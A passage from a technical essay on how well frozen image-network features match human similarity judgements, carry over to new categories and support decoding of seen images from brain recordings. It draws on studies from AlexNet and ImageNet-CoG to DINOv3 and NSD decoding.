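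They used 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices and simulated 20 million for VGG-16. They then fitted a short list of non-negative dimensions to predict each set of choices, which gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each was mainly visual, such as "round" or "green", mainly semantic, such as "food-related", or a mixture.

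Most of the human dimensions were semantic, whereas visual and mixed dimensions dominated in the network. The two similarity patterns had a correlation of 0.55, but dimensions that seemed to match could still differ. For example, one dimension in each set appeared to represent animals. The human one was high for animals generally, while the network's was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. Visual features also dominated in CLIP, which learns from captions, though less strongly.

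Cages are close to animals in this space, probably because the two often appear together or share a texture. A dimension on which they are similar can still help a readout recognise animals, and it would improve accuracy on a labelled test set if the test pictures had the same associations. But a decoding error along this dimension could lead the readout to label an animal as a cage.

The size of the mismatch also depends on how different the pictures are. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, with penguins under birds and birds under animals. If distances followed such a hierarchy, two breeds of dog would be close together, a dog and a fish further apart, and a dog and a lorry further still. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected a new set of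 odd-one-out judgements, called Levels, to test different levels of a hierarchy separately:

- *Class-boundary* questions test whether a network can tell where one category ends and another begins. Image classifiers and networks trained to match pictures with captions did well here. ViT-L, an image classifier, agreed with people 93.7% of the time, above the 89.2% agreement among people themselves. Other networks did worse, such as CapPa, which learned to write captions and scored 70.4%.
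- *Fine-grained* questions ask for subtle distinctions within a category. Most networks scored between 46.0% and 57.7%, where people agreed with one another 65.9% of the time.
- *Coarse-grained* questions compare three broadly different things. The networks scored between 36.1% and 57.4%, compared with 61.9% for people. The lowest score belonged to ViT-B, an image classifier, and was barely above chance.

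In ViT-B, feature vectors for lizards lay close to those for some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. This fits how classifiers are trained, since the loss requires them to separate the categories but does little to place "lizard" nearer to "fish" than to "fern".

As early evidence for AlexNet's features, Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that the nearest neighbours of a dog or an elephant were mostly the same kind of animal. This shows that the features grouped these images largely by class, but a network could do equally well on that test even if its larger distances had little relation to meaning.

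### Changing the distances to fit human judgements

If a network's vectors contain the right information, one can try to correct the distances between them with a linear transformation fitted to human similarity judgements. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) examines this transformation more closely. Three objects picked at random usually belong to different broad categories, so people's judgements of them mainly reflect those categories. A transformation fitted only to such judgements emphasises the difference between animals and vehicles over the difference between two dogs. The survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes a remedy that adds a second objective to preserve the similarities between pictures that are close together in the original space. The transformed vectors agreed better with people's judgements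 and also worked better in several computer vision tasks.

In the 2024 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues changed the networks themselves. They first fitted a linear transformation of one large "teacher" network's feature vectors to human judgements. They then grouped ImageNet pictures by their distances in the transformed space, drew sets of three from these groups, and recorded how similar each pair in a set was in that space. They fine-tuned other networks to reproduce these similarities.

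Afterwards, the networks scored between 65.7% and 68.6% on the coarse-grained questions. They could exceed the 61.9% agreement among people because the researchers compared them with the majority answer, not with individuals. Pictures from the same basic category tended to move closer together, while pictures from different broad categories moved apart, and lizards ended up near other animals.

To fine-tune AlexNet in this way, Wen and colleagues would have had to refit their feature decoder. A linear transformation is easier to add because one can apply it to the decoded vectors, but it also enlarges the decoder's errors in any direction that it stretches.

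### Predicting clusters from concepts

Human judgements are expensive to collect, and an odd-one-out score doesn't name the concepts that a space groups together. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, developed a method that does both jobs with labelled concepts. An ordinary probe predicts a concept from a feature vector. A *reverse probe* starts from the concepts in a picture and predicts where its vector lies:

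1. Sort the feature vectors into a fixed number of clusters, usually 1,000, so that vectors close together in straight-line distance share a cluster.
2. Describe each picture by a long list of concepts, including objects, scenes, materials and textures. Most of these labels come from other trained classifiers, since few pictures have complete human labels.
3. Train a linear model to predict a picture's cluster from its concepts, and test it on other pictures.

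The score is the normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the concepts don't help to predict the cluster and 100 if they determine it completely. A high score means that pictures whose feature vectors are close together share describable properties.

Reverse probing can detect structure that a linear probe misses. Suppose red squares are at (0, 1), blue squares at (0, 0), blue circles at (5, 1) and red circles at (5, 0). No straight line separates red from blue, so a linear probe for colour fails. But colour and shape together determine the cluster, so a reverse probe succeeds. Red squares are grouped together in the space even though it has no single direction for "red".

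Laina and colleagues applied the method mainly to networks that had learned from ImageNet pictures without labels. Networks with more accurate linear probes generally had higher reverse-probing scores, but there were clear exceptions. DINO had a linear-probe accuracy of 75.3% on ImageNet and a reverse-probing score of 68.7. PCL-v2's linear-probe accuracy was almost eight percentage points lower, at 67.6%, but concepts explained its clusters about as well, with a reverse-probing score of 68.9. A ResNet-50 trained with labels scored 83.2 in reverse probing, though this comparison favours it because the concepts included the ImageNet labels it had learned.

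The method also revealed groupings that ImageNet's labels can't describe. Two clusters from one network matched the label "French horn", and the reverse probe confused them until the researchers added concepts such as "person" and "human hand". One apparently contained horns with players and the other horns alone. For the older network MoCo-v1, adding scenes to the ImageNet labels raised the score by 2.9 points, slightly more than adding other objects did. For the newer MoCo-v3, adding scenes raised it by only 0.3 points.

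One could run the same test, reverse probing, on layer 7 of AlexNet by clustering its vectors for film frames and predicting each frame's cluster from what the frame shows. A high score would mean that a decoding error is fairly harmless as long as the estimate stays in the right cluster. But reverse probing counts all wrong clusters as equally wrong, regardless of how the clusters are arranged, so even with a high score, an estimate that falls outside a cluster of lizards could fall in a cluster of ferns.

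## How well the features carry over to new categories

A readout can learn a new word only if the frozen layers still distinguish the pictures it applies to from the rest. Wen and colleagues assumed that AlexNet's layer 7 does this for a wide range of words when they called it "generalizable". But features can generalise in several ways, and some are much easier than others:

- *New pictures of old categories.* A network that learned "leopard" from photographs receives another photograph of a leopard, or a drawing of one.
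- *Coarser groupings of old categories.* The new word covers several categories that the network already separates, as "bird" covers the king penguin and the other birds on AlexNet's list.
- *Unseen categories.* None of the labels used in training covers the new word.
- *New tasks or kinds of image.* The features have to help outline an object instead of naming it, for example, or describe chest X-rays instead of photographs.

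The 15-word readout mostly tests coarser groupings of things AlexNet had already learned to name, such as particular birds, insects, fruits, cars, ships and airplanes. "Natural scene" also overlaps with ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include valley, volcano, seashore and coral reef. "Indoor", "outdoor", "people", "face" and "exercise" are further from the original labels, but the overall error rate of 13.16% doesn't show how the readout did on those five.

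Wen and colleagues took both the training and the test pictures from ImageNet, and AlexNet may have been trained on some of them. The readout's accuracy is therefore weak evidence about unseen categories and no evidence about other kinds of image.

### The early evidence

The evidence for the wider claim comes from Razavian and colleagues' experiments with OverFeat. For four of the tasks, the table compares the plain version and the "augmented" version, which used extra training pictures, with the best method that used no neural network. Scores are mean average precision for the first and last rows and accuracy for the other two.

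| Task | Plain frozen vectors | Augmented | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kinds of object (Pascal VOC) | 73.9 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| 200 bird species | 53.3 | 61.8 | 56.8 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 74.7 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| 9 attributes of people, such as "has glasses" | 70.8 | 73.0 | 69.9 |

The first row is weak evidence about new categories, because it tests new pictures of old ones. Razavian and colleagues call ImageNet "more-or-less a superset of Pascal VOC". The flowers are a better test, since ImageNet's 1,000 categories include very few of them. On birds and flowers, the plain vectors did worse than the best rival method, though the rivals used extra information, such as marked body parts for the birds and outlines for the flowers. The result on attributes of people is perhaps the most impressive, because nobody had trained OverFeat to detect glasses or long sleeves.

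Razavian and colleagues took their feature vectors from the counterpart of AlexNet's layer 6. They had expected that deeper layers might become too specialised for the original task. When they trained a classifier on each layer in turn for the Pascal VOC objects, the score generally rose with depth but stopped rising at the last two fully connected layers.

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured this specialisation in networks with AlexNet's architecture. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two groups of 500 and trained one network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the other group's categories. Copying seven layers leaves only the output layer to train, and that is the only layer Wen and colleagues trained.

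Accuracy could drop because the copied features are too specific to the old categories, or because the new upper layers don't work well with the frozen ones. Layers that train together adapt to each other, and that fit can be hard to recover once some of them are frozen. To separate the two causes, Yosinski and colleagues repeated the procedure with layers copied from a network trained on the same 500 categories, so that unfamiliar categories couldn't account for any loss.

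Training all eight layers together gave 62.5% accuracy. Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly to the other group of categories. Freezing the layers up to layer 3, 4 or 5 reduced accuracy, mainly because the new layers didn't fit the frozen ones. At layers 6 and 7 this mismatch had nearly disappeared, and most of the loss came from features specific to the old categories. With seven layers frozen, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points.

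Dividing ImageNet's categories at random produces two similar groups. ImageNet has 13 kinds of cat, for instance, so each group gets about six or seven. Yosinski and colleagues therefore made a second division, with 551 man-made categories in one group and 449 natural ones in the other. The accuracy loss with seven frozen layers then rose to 25 percentage points.

AlexNet trained on both natural and man-made things, so we should expect a smaller loss of accuracy for words like "ship" and "flower". But the experiment shows that layer 7 doesn't suit every new set of labels equally well. The learned features still did far better than random ones. When the frozen layers had random weights, accuracy fell to near chance from the third layer on, although other training settings might have improved that result.

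### Moving away from ImageNet in five steps

In *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (2020), Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues replaced the division into two groups with a graded measure of distance. Their benchmark, ImageNet-CoG, starts from the 21,841 categories in the full ImageNet collection. They removed the 1,000 on which networks usually train and every broader category that contains one of them, such as "cat", which contains "tiger cat". Other exclusions, including all categories of people and any category with fewer than 782 pictures, left 5,146 categories.

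To measure how close an unseen category is to the original ones, they used *Lin similarity*, which depends on the WordNet hierarchy:

similarity(a, b) = 2 × I(common) / (I(a) + I(b))

Here "common" is the most specific WordNet category that contains both a and b. The information content I of a category is −log p, where p is the share of all categories that fall under it. Broad categories have a large p and therefore low information content.

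Suppose a hierarchy has 1,000 categories, of which 10 are cats and 400 are animals. Each kind of cat has p = 0.001 and I = 6.91, while "cat" has I = 4.61. Two kinds of cat have a similarity of 2 × 4.61 / 13.82, or about 0.67. A cat and a fish that share only the category "animal", with I = 0.92, have a similarity of 0.13.

Sariyildiz and colleagues scored each unseen category by its similarity to the closest of the original 1,000 categories. They ranked the unseen categories by this score and formed five sets of 1,000, from L1 (most similar) to L5 (least similar). They then froze 31 trained networks and, for each network, fitted a separate linear readout for the original categories and for each of the five sets. Each category had 732 to 1,300 training pictures and 50 test pictures. The table shows the accuracy of six of the networks.

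| Network | Original 1,000 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 74.1% | 66.1% | 61.0% | 57.0% | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| ResNet50 | 75.8% | 67.9% | 63.1% | 59.0% | 58.1% | 52.0% |
| ResNet50 with CutMix | 78.3% | 64.8% | 58.5% | 54.7% | 52.9% | 45.8% |
| ResNet50 trained by DINO, without labels | 74.8% | 71.1% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 62.6% | 57.6% |
| DeiT-B, distilled | 84.2% | 73.7% | 68.1% | 64.4% | 63.4% | 57.5% |
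| CLIP | 73.4% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 63.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

VGG19 is the most similar to AlexNet, as a plain convolutional network with 4,096 numbers in its penultimate layer. Its accuracy fell by 26.4 points between the original categories and L5, to 47.7%, but guessing among the 1,000 possible answers would give only 0.1%. The features clearly carry over to categories far from the training labels, though less well as the categories get further away.

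Accuracy on the original categories poorly predicted accuracy on distant ones. All ten networks trained without labels were less accurate than the standard ResNet50 on the original 1,000 categories, but eight of them were more accurate on L5. DeiT-S, a transformer about the size of ResNet50, was 3.8 points more accurate than ResNet50 on the original categories but half a point less accurate on L5.

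Some methods that raised a labelled network's accuracy on the original categories lowered it on all five new sets. One was CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion. Two versions of MixUp, which blends whole pictures, had the same effect, as did retraining with several labels per picture. Distillation, in which a network learns from another network's outputs, avoided the problem. One distilled ResNet50 reached 80.1% on the original categories and still scored 52.2% on L5.

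Networks trained on large web collections, such as CLIP, also did well. Sariyildiz and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because those collections may have included the "unseen" categories.

At least part of the fall from L1 to L5 comes from the features, rather than from the distant sets being harder for any network. When ResNet50 was fine-tuned on each set, the frozen features fell further behind the fine-tuned ones as the distance grew. How steep the fall looks also depends on the measure of similarity. Ranking the same categories by the similarity of their written descriptions made the most distant sets noticeably easier.

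"Unseen" means only that training included no label for the category. Some of the things in L1 to L5 appear, unlabelled, in ImageNet's ordinary training pictures. Sariyildiz and colleagues found several cases but think they are too few to affect the results much.

### How training on labels can remove what a later word needs

When a network is trained to label photographs of a flying bird and a perched bird both as "bird", the loss depends only on the probability of "bird", so distinguishing the two photographs doesn't lower it. If the difference between them makes the logits less certain, suppressing that difference reduces the loss.

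The step that replaces negative results with zero can then remove the difference completely. Suppose two units in the penultimate layer compute the sums (−3, 2) for the flying bird and (−1, 2) for the perched one. Replacing the negative numbers with zero gives both pictures the vector (0, 2). No readout can tell "flying" from "perched" using this vector, whatever its form and however many labelled examples it gets. This loss is more serious than a difference that falls in one readout's null space, because another readout can still use that difference.

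In practice, the features usually lose only part of the information needed to tell new categories apart. The two birds might have the vectors (0.02, 2) and (0, 2), which a readout could separate with a very large weight on the first number. But the penalty on large weights discourages this, and small irrelevant differences between pictures could easily hide a difference of 0.02, so the readout would need many more examples to detect it.

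This process can lead to the tight clusters that Papyan and colleagues found after prolonged training. The clusters make the old categories very easy to tell apart, but they remove the differences within each one.

The results with very few examples in ImageNet-CoG fit this explanation. Sariyildiz and colleagues also trained readouts on as little as one picture per category:

| Network | Original 1,000, one picture each | Original 1,000, all pictures | L5, one picture each | L5, all pictures |
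|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 12.2% | 52.0% |
| ResNet50 with CutMix | 66.8% | 78.3% | 11.4% | 45.8% |
| ResNet50 trained by DINO | 23.6% | 74.8% | 12.6% | 57.6% |

The CutMix network reached 66.8% accuracy with a single picture of each original category, presumably because its feature vectors for pictures of the same category were close together. On L5, it did worst of the three networks, even with all the training pictures. DINO's network, which had no labels for grouping pictures by category during training, started far behind on the original categories but ended ahead on the distant ones.

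This is the closest to direct evidence that fitting a network to a fixed list of labels makes its features less useful for later ones, but it isn't conclusive. The benchmark doesn't measure how tightly the vectors cluster, and DINO's training differs from ordinary training in other ways besides not using labels. The distilled ResNet50 also shows that a network can fit the original labels better without losing accuracy elsewhere.

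Networks trained on labels also retain a lot of information they don't strictly need. OverFeat's vectors carried information about people's glasses and sleeves, and ResNet50 could still tell apart about half of the pictures in L5. One reason may be that distinguishing 1,000 categories requires a wide range of features. A network trained only on "bird" and "car" would have less need to represent fur, windows or leaves.

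### Frozen features in 2025 and 2026

Leading general-purpose image networks no longer depend on a fixed list of categories. Some learn from pictures alone, and others learn to match pictures with captions, which can be about anything.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a network with 6.7 billion weights, trained to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture and to fill in the features of hidden patches. Its feature vector for a whole picture has 4,096 numbers, as many as AlexNet's layer 7. The paper compared it with its predecessor, DINOv2, and with two networks trained on captions, Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2. All four networks were frozen, and the readouts were linear.

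| Test | DINOv3 | DINOv2 | Perception Encoder | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 88.4% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Sketches of ImageNet categories | 71.3% | 65.4% | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| Objects in unusual views (ObjectNet) | 79.0% | 66.4% | 80.2% | 78.6% |
| Kinds of scene (Places205) | 70.0% | 68.2% | 71.3% | 70.5% |
| Plant and animal species (iNaturalist 2021) | 89.8% | 86.1% | 87.0% | 82.7% |

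The first three rows give results for a single readout, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested on new pictures of the same categories. The sketch results show how much harder the task becomes when the style changes. The last two rows use new readouts for new lists of labels. A frozen network trained without labels now does far better on ImageNet photographs than AlexNet, which was trained for that task and has an accuracy of 56.5%.

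It is hard to say whether any of these categories are new to DINOv3. Its training pictures included all of ImageNet, and so the pictures in all five ImageNet-CoG sets. One training batch in ten contained only pictures from the standard 1,000 categories. Siméoni and colleagues also searched a pool of about 17 billion Instagram pictures for ones that resembled existing research collections.

Selecting the training pictures had a large effect on iNaturalist species classification. In shorter training runs, a network trained on unselected pictures scored 70.1%, and one trained on the final mixture scored 87.0%. On ImageNet, the score rose only from 84.8% to 87.2%. Even when a network is trained without labels, how well its features work for a given set of categories still depends on the choice of training pictures.

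Features that work well for one task may not work well for another. As training continued, accuracy on ImageNet kept rising, but accuracy at labelling individual parts of a picture began to fall after about 200,000 steps. In the largest network, it ended below its early level. Siméoni and colleagues had to add another term to the loss to fix this.

The caption-trained networks were also weak at finding other pictures of the same building or artwork by comparing feature vectors. On artworks from the Metropolitan Museum, DINOv3 scored 55.4, while the caption-trained Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 scored 10.6 and 13.9. Captions rarely identify a particular object, so training on them may not teach a network to distinguish one vase from another. But this test uses distances between vectors, and a trained classifier might distinguish the objects better.

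#### When a middle layer is better

The best features for a new task are often not in the last layer. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, trained their network only to match pictures and videos with text, then tested the frozen features of its intermediate layers. Some of these features performed as well as or better than those of networks designed for the task, such as DINOv2 for tasks that depend on location, including tracking and depth estimation. The best layer varied by task, and the output layer didn't provide these features directly.

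Later versions of Perception Encoder were trained to bring features from its middle layers to the output. Siméoni and colleagues compared the original with a version adapted for spatial tasks, using each network's output features to locate the main object in a picture, with no training for the task. On three sets of pictures, the original succeeded between 13.5% and 18.2% of the time, and the adapted version between 43.9% and 56.0%. Not all of the gain came from the network's own middle layers, because the adapted version also learned from SAM 2, a model that outlines objects.

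AlexNet shows a milder form of the same pattern, with layer 6 doing slightly better than layer 7 on Caltech-101. The penultimate layer is a convenient place to attach a new classifier, but it may not be the best one. Switching layers would have been harder for Wen and colleagues than switching category labels, because a new layer would have required a new feature decoder.

### What the readout learns from its examples

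In all these tests of new labels, the readout received labelled examples of the new categories, so its success doesn't show that the network had already formed those categories.

The fewer examples the readout is trained on, the more its accuracy depends on the network's features. A readout trained on one picture of an unfamiliar tool has no information about how such tools vary, so if it classifies the next picture correctly, the network must have given the two pictures similar vectors. ResNet50's 12.2% on L5 with one picture per category is therefore quite strong evidence about the features, even though the score is low. With hundreds of pictures per category, the readout can learn which combinations of features matter.

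Much of the accuracy on distant categories comes from training the classifier on pictures of those categories. On the distant categories in L5, ResNet50's accuracy rose from 33.8% with 16 pictures per category to 44.4% with 128 and 52.0% with all of them. On the original categories, accuracy was 71.0% with 16 pictures per category, and using all of them added less than five percentage points.

Wen and colleagues had nearly 1,400 training pictures for each of their 15 words, slightly more than the maximum in ImageNet-CoG. Their error rate therefore measures how well layer 7's features work when training pictures are very plentiful. A learning curve for the same 15 words would be more informative about the features, particularly if "indoor" and "exercise" needed many more pictures than "bird".

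The size of the readout matters too. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes an X-ray classifier that adds about 2.1 million trainable parameters to the frozen DINOv3, compared with 61,455 in the 15-word readout. Siméoni and colleagues trained an object detector with 100 million parameters on the frozen network, using two large collections of images with marked objects. It scored 65.6 on the standard COCO test, slightly above the 65.3 of a rival system with 2 billion trainable parameters. This is a strong result for the frozen features, but a detector of that size can also learn a great deal by itself.

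A linear readout's accuracy can depend on how it is trained. *CanViT* (2026) reports new linear readouts for five smaller DINOv3 networks. Each matched or exceeded the best accuracy the network's makers had previously reported on ImageNet pictures with revised labels. A low score for a new category may therefore reflect the readout's training as well as the features.

Labelled photographs of common categories, such as birds and ships, are easy to find. The need for examples is a greater obstacle for a rare species or a newly invented device, because there may be only a handful of pictures to train the classifier on.

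## Putting words to feature vectors decoded from the brain

Wen and colleagues trained a readout that chose the wrong word for 13.16% of its test photographs when given exact vectors from AlexNet's layer 7. When it was given vectors estimated from brain activity, its first choice was wrong for about half of the film frames. Whether other words could later replace the original 15 also depends on the quality of these estimates, because a readout for a new word is useful only if the feature decoder can produce vectors that fit the word.

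### From films to feature vectors

Wen and colleagues scanned each of their three volunteers for about 11.5 hours. The training film lasted 2.4 hours and contained 374 clips of people, animals, landscapes and indoor scenes. Each volunteer watched it twice. The test film lasted 40 minutes and contained 598 other clips, and each volunteer watched it ten times. Every 2 seconds, the scanner recorded the activity of each *voxel*, a small block of brain tissue about 3.5 mm wide. Averaging the repeated viewings removed much of the activity unrelated to the film, so the test recordings were far cleaner than a recording of a single viewing.

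The decoding had four steps:

1. Run the training film through AlexNet and compress the layer 7 vectors with principal component analysis (PCA). For this film, 2,804 components hold 99% of the variance in the 4,096 numbers. Cross-validation determined how many components the decoder used.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts each component from the activity of all the voxels in the visual cortex, with an L2 penalty. This is called *ridge regression*. The training film provides 4,320 time points.
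3. Apply the regression to a recording from the test film and convert the estimated components back into 4,096 numbers.
4. Give these numbers to the 15-word readout.

The estimates are rough. For layer 1, which Wen and colleagues used to reconstruct the pictures, the estimated features had an average correlation of only 0.30 with the true ones. They describe the accuracy for the other layers as comparable.

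A rough estimate of the feature vector can still produce the right word, because at most 14 directions in layer 7's feature space affect the probabilities of the 15 words, and errors along the other directions don't change them. But linear regression can also produce negative numbers, which layer 7 never does, so the readout may have to classify vectors unlike any it was trained on.

The test film's clips were also short, averaging about 4 seconds, compared with 23 seconds in the training film. The blood response that the scanner measures peaks about 4 seconds after a picture appears, so activity from one clip can overlap with activity from the next. If a clip of a car follows one of a bird, the estimated vector may contain features of both.

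### How often the words were right

Wen and colleagues reported the accuracy of the words for one 8-minute segment of the test film. Human observers labelled one frame for every 2 seconds of the segment, and 214 of these frames fitted one of the 15 words. The table shows how often the correct word was among the one, two or three most probable words. In the second row, the decoder was trained on one volunteer's recordings and tested on another's.

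| Decoder | Top word | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 47.7% | 65.4% | 71.8% |
| Different person | 24.9% | 40.0% | 51.8% |
| Random guessing | 6.9% | 14.4% | 22.3% |

With each of the three volunteers' own decoders, the correct word ranked first for 91, 108 and 107 of the 214 frames. Brain activity therefore carries information about these categories, and the estimated vectors preserve enough of it for a readout trained only on photographs to use.

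Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. If "people" were the right label for a quarter of the frames, a decoder that always answered "people" would score 25%, about the same as the average different-person result. This objection is weaker for the same-person result, because a single label would have to fit nearly half the frames to match it. The 214 frames also aren't independent, since a typical clip contributes about two of them. Wen and colleagues' statistical test treats them as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

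The paper's main text doesn't report how accurately the readout classified the same frames from their true layer 7 vectors, so we can't tell how much of the error comes from the brain decoding. If that accuracy were 85%, most of the error would come from the feature decoder, but if it were 55%, even a perfect decoder would only raise accuracy from 47.7% to 55%. We can't infer the readout's accuracy on these frames from its low error rate on photographs, because film frames may be blurred or show several things at once. Measuring it would require only the labelled frames and AlexNet.

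Accuracy fell by about half when the decoder came from another person. Wen and colleagues had aligned the volunteers' brains by their folds and by the density of myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. This alignment was good enough for layer 1, where another person's decoder was only slightly less accurate. Later methods try to handle differences between people better. *ZEBRA* (2025), which reconstructs pictures from brain activity, is trained without recordings from the person it decodes, and its performance approaches that of some methods that do train on them. The paper calls this "zero-shot" decoding, meaning that it works on new people rather than new categories.

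Wen and colleagues chose the 15 words to cover content common to both films, so their experiment didn't test new categories. The decoder had learned from brain recordings made while people watched birds, cars and faces, although without those labels. The result shows that one can add words for familiar content without labelling any brain recordings, but a word for something absent from the training film might still fail.

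### Naming categories absent from the brain recordings

Horikawa and Kamitani tested new categories, using category averages instead of a trained classifier. Five people looked at 1,200 training pictures, eight from each of 150 categories, and then at 50 test pictures, one from each of 50 other categories. They saw each test picture 35 times. In a separate session, they closed their eyes and imagined objects from the 50 test categories.

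The list of possible answers contained the 50 test categories and 15,322 others from ImageNet. None of these categories had appeared in the decoder's training pictures. Adding a category required labelled pictures but no brain recordings.

The main measure of accuracy was a choice between the correct category and one of the 15,322 others, so guessing would be right half the time. Horikawa and Kamitani plotted the accuracies but didn't state percentages in the text. Accuracy was significantly above 50% for every layer of the network when people saw the objects, and for every layer except the first when they imagined them. Layers 5 and 6 gave the best results, whereas Wen and colleagues used layer 7.

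Horikawa and Kamitani also ran the identification with the true vectors of the test pictures. In that case, layer 8 did slightly worse than layer 7, so the advantage of the middle layers didn't come only from errors in decoding the top layer.

Twenty of the 50 test categories happened to be among the 1,000 that the network was trained to label. Results were qualitatively similar for the other 30, so the vectors were useful even for categories that were absent from both the network's labels and the brain decoder's training data. This is the best evidence from brain recordings that the features are general.

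However, a choice between two categories is an easy test. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, worked out how easy. Suppose the test items fall into k equally common groups. The decoder can't distinguish items within a group, so it gets those comparisons right half the time, and it gets comparisons between groups right with probability q. Its expected accuracy is then

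accuracy = 0.5/k + (1 − 1/k) × q

A decoder that distinguishes only animals from non-animals has k = 2 and, at best, q = 1, which gives an accuracy of 75%. With ten groups and q = 1, the accuracy is 95%, even though the decoder can't distinguish members of the same group. An accuracy above 50% therefore shows that the estimated vectors contain some information about the object, but that information could be quite coarse.

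When Horikawa and Kamitani ranked 1,000 candidate categories by their match with the estimated vector, the higher-ranked ones tended to be closer to the correct category in the WordNet hierarchy. This held for layers 3 to 8. The result suggests that distances in these layers partly follow meaning, so a decoding error often leads to a related word. But a decoder that could tell only animals from objects would also rank animals above tools when someone looked at a duck, so the result doesn't show how finely the decoder can distinguish categories.

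### Every estimate is a mixture of training vectors

The training film can limit what a ridge decoder is able to express, however many pictures are available for the readout. Shirakawa and colleagues derive this from the formula for ridge regression. Let X be a table of the training recordings, with one row per recording and one column per voxel. Let Y be the table of the corresponding feature vectors, again with one row each. For a new recording x, the estimated feature vector is

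ŷ = Yᵀm, where m = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x

Here λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. If y₁ to yₙ are the n training vectors, this means

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ

The decoder's output is always a weighted sum of the feature vectors from its training data. The brain recording determines the weights, but it can't introduce a direction missing from the training vectors. Shirakawa and colleagues use the term *output dimension collapse* for this confinement to a limited part of the feature space.

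For a small example, take a brain with two voxels and a feature space with three numbers. The training film has only two frames:

| Frame | Brain activity | Feature vector |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | (1, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (0, 4, 0) |

With λ = 1, the weights m are simply half the activity of the two voxels. Now the person sees a giraffe, whose true feature vector is (1, 0, 5), and the brain activity is (1, 0.6). The weights are 0.5 and 0.3, so the estimate is

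0.5 × (4, 0, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 4, 0) = (2, 1.2, 0)

Suppose a new readout takes the first number as the logit for "bird", the second for "car" and the third for "giraffe". It labels the true vector "giraffe" and the estimate "bird". The estimate's third number is 0 for every possible recording, so the readout can choose "giraffe" only when the other two logits are negative. Training the readout on more photographs of giraffes wouldn't help, because the decoder's output lacks the information the readout needs.

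The choice of training film restricts which vectors the decoder can produce, and therefore which words the classifier can correctly assign. A laboratory that picks clips of birds and cars has already made some decisions about categories, even if nobody labels the clips. A decoded vector can therefore be "independent of the definition of categories", as Wen and colleagues put it, only in a limited sense.

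The training film doesn't have to show every category someone might later want to name. A giraffe has legs like a horse's and patches like those of other patterned animals, and the grassland around it appears in other clips. If the film contains enough of these features in different combinations, a weighted sum of its clips' feature vectors may come close to the vector of a giraffe.

Wen and colleagues' training vectors may not cover the whole feature space. Their 4,320 training time points outnumber the 4,096 features, which is enough in principle, but they come from only 374 clips, and frames from the same clip tend to be similar. PCA also restricts the decoder's output. If the decoder kept the 2,804 components that hold 99% of the variance, its output could never vary along the other 1,292 directions, and keeping fewer components would exclude more.

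Those directions account for at most 1% of the variance in the training film, so they probably matter little for the 15 words. They could matter more for a new word, because a direction that hardly varied among the film's clips may distinguish an object the film never showed.

### Leaving whole kinds of picture out of training

Shirakawa and colleagues looked for this problem in the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a large set of brain recordings from eight people looking at everyday photographs. Several recent methods estimate CLIP feature vectors from these recordings, and an image generator then turns the vectors into realistic pictures. The generator replaces the readout, but the first stage is the same kind of feature decoding.

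The photographs had little variety for such a large set. When Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the CLIP vectors of the captions on a two-dimensional map, they found about 40 clusters. Each cluster could be described by a single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The test photographs fell largely into the same clusters as the training photographs. The count is approximate because it comes from visual inspection of the map.

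They then ran two identification tests, using the recordings of one person.

The *sample* test compared each estimated vector with the true vector of its test photograph and with the vectors of all 8,859 training photographs. An estimate counted as correct only if its test photograph was the best match. Estimates of CLIP vectors were correct almost 0% of the time, while estimates of vectors from intermediate layers of VGG19 had moderate success.

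This test is stricter than category labeling requires. If the estimate for a giraffe photograph is closest to a different giraffe photograph, it fails the test but still gives the right label. CLIP and VGG19 are also hard to compare here, because the two sets of estimates came from different decoding methods as well as different feature spaces.

The cluster test is more relevant to new words. Shirakawa and colleagues removed every training photograph in one cluster, such as skiing, and refitted the decoder. They then estimated vectors for the test photographs in the missing cluster and matched them to the average vectors of all 40 clusters. As a control, they fitted another decoder to the same number of photographs but allowed the clusters to overlap.

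Accuracy fell substantially for every cluster when its photographs were missing from training, often to 0%, below the 2.5% expected from guessing. The estimates moved into other clusters. CLIP can easily distinguish skiing from tennis, and the average vector for skiing was among the candidates, but the decoder did not produce vectors close to it. Adding the word "skiing" to a readout would therefore have helped little.

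In the same experiment, comparisons between just two photographs often gave results above chance. A vector can fail to identify its own category and still be slightly closer to the correct photograph than to a random one. These results from real recordings show why Horikawa and Kamitani's two-way accuracies can't establish that a decoder would choose the right word from a long list.

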